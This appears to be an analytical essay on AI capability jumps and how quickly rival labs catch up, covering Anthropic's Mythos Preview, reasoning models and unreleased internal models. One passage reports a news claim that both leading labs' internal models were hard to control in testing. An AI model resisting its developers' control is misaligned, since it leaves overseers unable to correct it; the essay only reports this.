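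More spending can also look like a jump in ability. Across 21 large organizations, the number of recorded serious software flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models to search for such flaws, so Epoch AI can't tell how much of the increase came from a better model and how much from more searching. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already checked, reported that Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in it.

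### Was Mythos simply a larger model?

thezvi's explanation for the jump is that Mythos Preview was larger than Anthropic's Opus models. Larger models are generally more capable, so a lab that adds a new size gets a gain on top of its usual progress, but it gets that gain only once. Anthropic has not disclosed the model's size, but it charged five times as much for each token (a word or piece of a word) as it did for Opus 4.6.

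The next Opus model fits this explanation. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 nine days after announcing Mythos Preview and conceded that Opus 4.7 was weaker, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). Opus 4.7 was only one point above the old trend, within the margin of error. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, thezvi takes this as further evidence that the extra gain came from size. A better training method might have improved Opus 4.7 as well, unless Anthropic found it too late to use.

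Later models in the Mythos class improved at the old rate. In June, Mythos 5 scored 2.4 points higher than the best version of Mythos Preview. That gain took nine weeks, a rate of almost 14 points a year. In September, after one more model, Anthropic called the jump "a one-time event" that had moved the whole trend line up.

Size is probably not the whole explanation, though. In July, Anthropic reported a score of 162.1 for Opus 5, compared with 161.3 for Mythos 5. If Opus models are still the smaller ones, they caught up with the larger class in three and a half months. Anthropic credits the April jump to specific advances by its human researchers, which it keeps secret. Size and research advances could both explain the jump if the researchers learned how to train a larger model well and Anthropic then brought some of the benefit to Opus.

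If size was the main cause of the jump, Christiano's argument should have applied. A lab can train a model of almost any size, so somebody could have built one halfway between Opus and Mythos and sold it earlier. Anthropic did not release one publicly. GPT-5.5 nearly matched Mythos's general ability about two weeks later, so competition kept Anthropic's lead short.

Price also matters, because AI Impacts predicted, using its example of the fast gun, that competition would make value for money improve more smoothly than raw performance. On a test of finding obscure information on the web, Mythos Preview scored 86.9% and Opus 4.6 scored 83.7%. Mythos Preview used about a fifth as many tokens, each at five times the price, so a customer would have gained about three percentage points for about the same money.

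### How quickly rivals caught up

OpenAI matched Mythos Preview on general ability within about a month. GPT-5.5 Pro, which was available by early May, scored 160 on the public index, and the estimates for Mythos Preview range from 160 to 161.5. The difference is well within the margin of error.

OpenAI took longer to catch up in cybersecurity. In early April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview reached a level expected on trend in early November. In late April, GPT-5.5 reached a level expected in late July, which left OpenAI about three and a half months behind. If OpenAI then improved at the normal rate, it caught up around August, four months after Anthropic's announcement. Both estimates have wide intervals, so the true lead could have been anywhere from a few weeks to most of a year.

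Reasoning models are an older example. On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, its first widely available models trained to work through a problem at length before answering. o1-mini scored 136.6 on the index. The previous leader was probably Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had scored 130 in June. Models without this training have improved by 6 points a year, so a model on the old trend would have scored about 131.4 in September, 5.3 points below o1-mini.

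At 6 points a year, a 5.3-point jump is more than ten months of progress. It was smaller in points than the jump at Mythos Preview but about twice as large in months, because progress was slower in 2024. Given the 90% interval for o1-mini's score, the jump could be anywhere from 3 to 13 months of progress.

Unlike Mythos Preview, reasoning models also changed the rate of progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares four measures of AI ability. On three of them, reasoning models brought a one-time jump and a trend two to three times as fast as before. The fourth, which gives models only five attempts at a task and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Labs made several changes over the same few months, including much heavier use of reinforcement learning, so reasoning may not be the only cause. Epoch AI has also estimated that the acceleration on the index began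 in April 2024, before o1.

OpenAI's rivals took several months to follow with their own reasoning models. DeepSeek released an open-weight reasoning model, R1, in January 2025 and described its training method. On Epoch AI's list of record holders, the first reasoning model from a lab other than OpenAI is Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, on March 31, 2025. That was six and a half months after o1-mini, and three and a half months after the full version of o1 set the previous record.

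| Capability | First lab | Next lab to match it | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1's score on the public index | OpenAI, December 17, 2024 | Google DeepMind, March 31, 2025 | 3.4 months |
| Mythos Preview's estimated score on the public index | Anthropic, April 7, 2026 | OpenAI, by early May 2026 | About a month or less |
| Mythos Preview's score on the cyber index | Anthropic, April 7, 2026 | OpenAI, around August 2026 if it improved at the usual rate | About 4 months |
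| GPT-6 Astra's score on the public index | OpenAI, September 2026 | Anthropic, by October 23, 2026 | Less than 2 months |

These leads are shorter than those in the early years of the race. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, still has the longest run at the top of the index, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

In the autumn of 2026, the top of the ranking changed every few weeks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166, two points more than Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Even then, the leader varied by subject. Astra held the record in math, but Anthropic's model was three points better at software engineering (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). By late October, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had tied Astra overall, and Google was closer to the top than it had been since February (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

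Anthropic then released Fable 5.2, which scored 174. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that this was above the trend for reasoning models before GPT-6 Astra. Two months of ordinary progress after Astra would have brought the frontier to a little over 168, so Fable 5.2 was five or six points higher than expected, or about five months of ordinary progress ahead. The true figure may be closer to three months, because Epoch AI revises old scores as it adds data. For example, it raised Fable 5.1's score from 164 to 166 between two reports. OpenAI responded with GPT-6.2 Astra, which took second place in a separate ranking by Artificial Analysis (2026).

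### Models that the public never sees

All these dates depend on when a lab chose to publish. Suppose a lab improves its internal model by 1.2 points a month and releases a new version every five months. Its staff see steady progress, while everyone else sees no change for five months and then a jump of six points, which is about the size of the jump at Mythos Preview.

Anthropic's staff saw at least one stage that the public missed, an early version of Mythos Preview that was about as good at cybersecurity as GPT-5.5. The April version was far better. But steady progress out of public view can't easily explain the whole jump, because Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 only two months earlier. Either Anthropic already had a better model in February and released a weaker one, or much of the gain came in those two months.

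Release dates can also hide who is ahead. DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the record in March 2025, about two weeks before OpenAI released o3, which took it back. OpenAI had shown o3's outstanding results months before its release. DeepMind therefore had the best public model for those two weeks, but OpenAI may have had a better unreleased one the whole time.

Outsiders can't always measure even the models they can use. Fable 5's safeguards block some requests, and *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* concludes that the safeguards made it impossible to measure the model's capabilities directly. Testing with them on understates what the underlying model can do, and Anthropic's own staff can work without those limits.

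The gap between public and internal models may have grown since then. In September, Anthropic mentioned two internal models that it had no plans to release. On November 24, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to control in internal tests. The report gives no scores, so "far more powerful" could mean half a year of progress (seven points on the index) or considerably more.

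Rivals can't distill a model that a lab keeps to itself, and if the lab never announces it, they don't know that it's possible. Mythos Preview was only partly secret, because Anthropic published its scores and price, so other labs could guess that a larger model was worth training. But Axios' report concerns both leading labs, which may each be far ahead of what the public has and still close to each other. In that case, a sudden public release would show a jump in capability without showing that one lab had a long lead.

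A hidden model could also extend its owner's lead by speeding up research. Suppose a lab is five months ahead and its internal model lets it progress 1.5 times as fast as its rivals. After a year it has made 18 months of progress to their 12, so its lead has grown to 11 months. Anthropic's staff estimated in April that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. The company calculated that its overall progress had sped up by less than a factor of two, because research also depends on computing power. METR, which tested several of these models before their release, suspects that the staff's estimates were too high.

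If Mythos Preview had set off growth of this kind, its successors should have moved further and further above the old trend, but through September they did not. Anthropic acknowledges that its measurements lag, so it would have had trouble detecting a very recent acceleration. Fable 5.2's November score is above the old trend, but one model is not enough to show that progress has sped up.

### How large a jump could still come?

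Since GPT-4, no jump on the general index has clearly exceeded a year of progress at the earlier rate. The largest was probably the arrival of reasoning models, which equaled around ten months of progress. Mythos Preview raised the frontier by a month or two overall and by about seven months in one area. Leads between the top labs have mostly lasted between a few weeks and four months. All of these figures come from what labs chose to publish.

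However, the record covers only the 3.7 years from GPT-4's release to November 2026. If jumps of more than a year arrive at random at an average rate of *r* per year, the chance of seeing none in that time is e^(−3.7*r*). That chance is 5% when *r* is 0.8, or one jump every fifteen months, and 48% when *r* is 0.2, or one every five years. The absence of such a jump is therefore good evidence that they happen less than once a year on average, but it can't rule out one in the next few years.

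The measured advances also built on existing kinds of models. Mythos Preview was probably a larger version of a familiar kind of model, and reasoning models are language models with additional training. At least two labs could follow each time because they already had similar models and enough chips. A method that only one lab was working on would be a harder test of competition, but the index does not yet include such a case.
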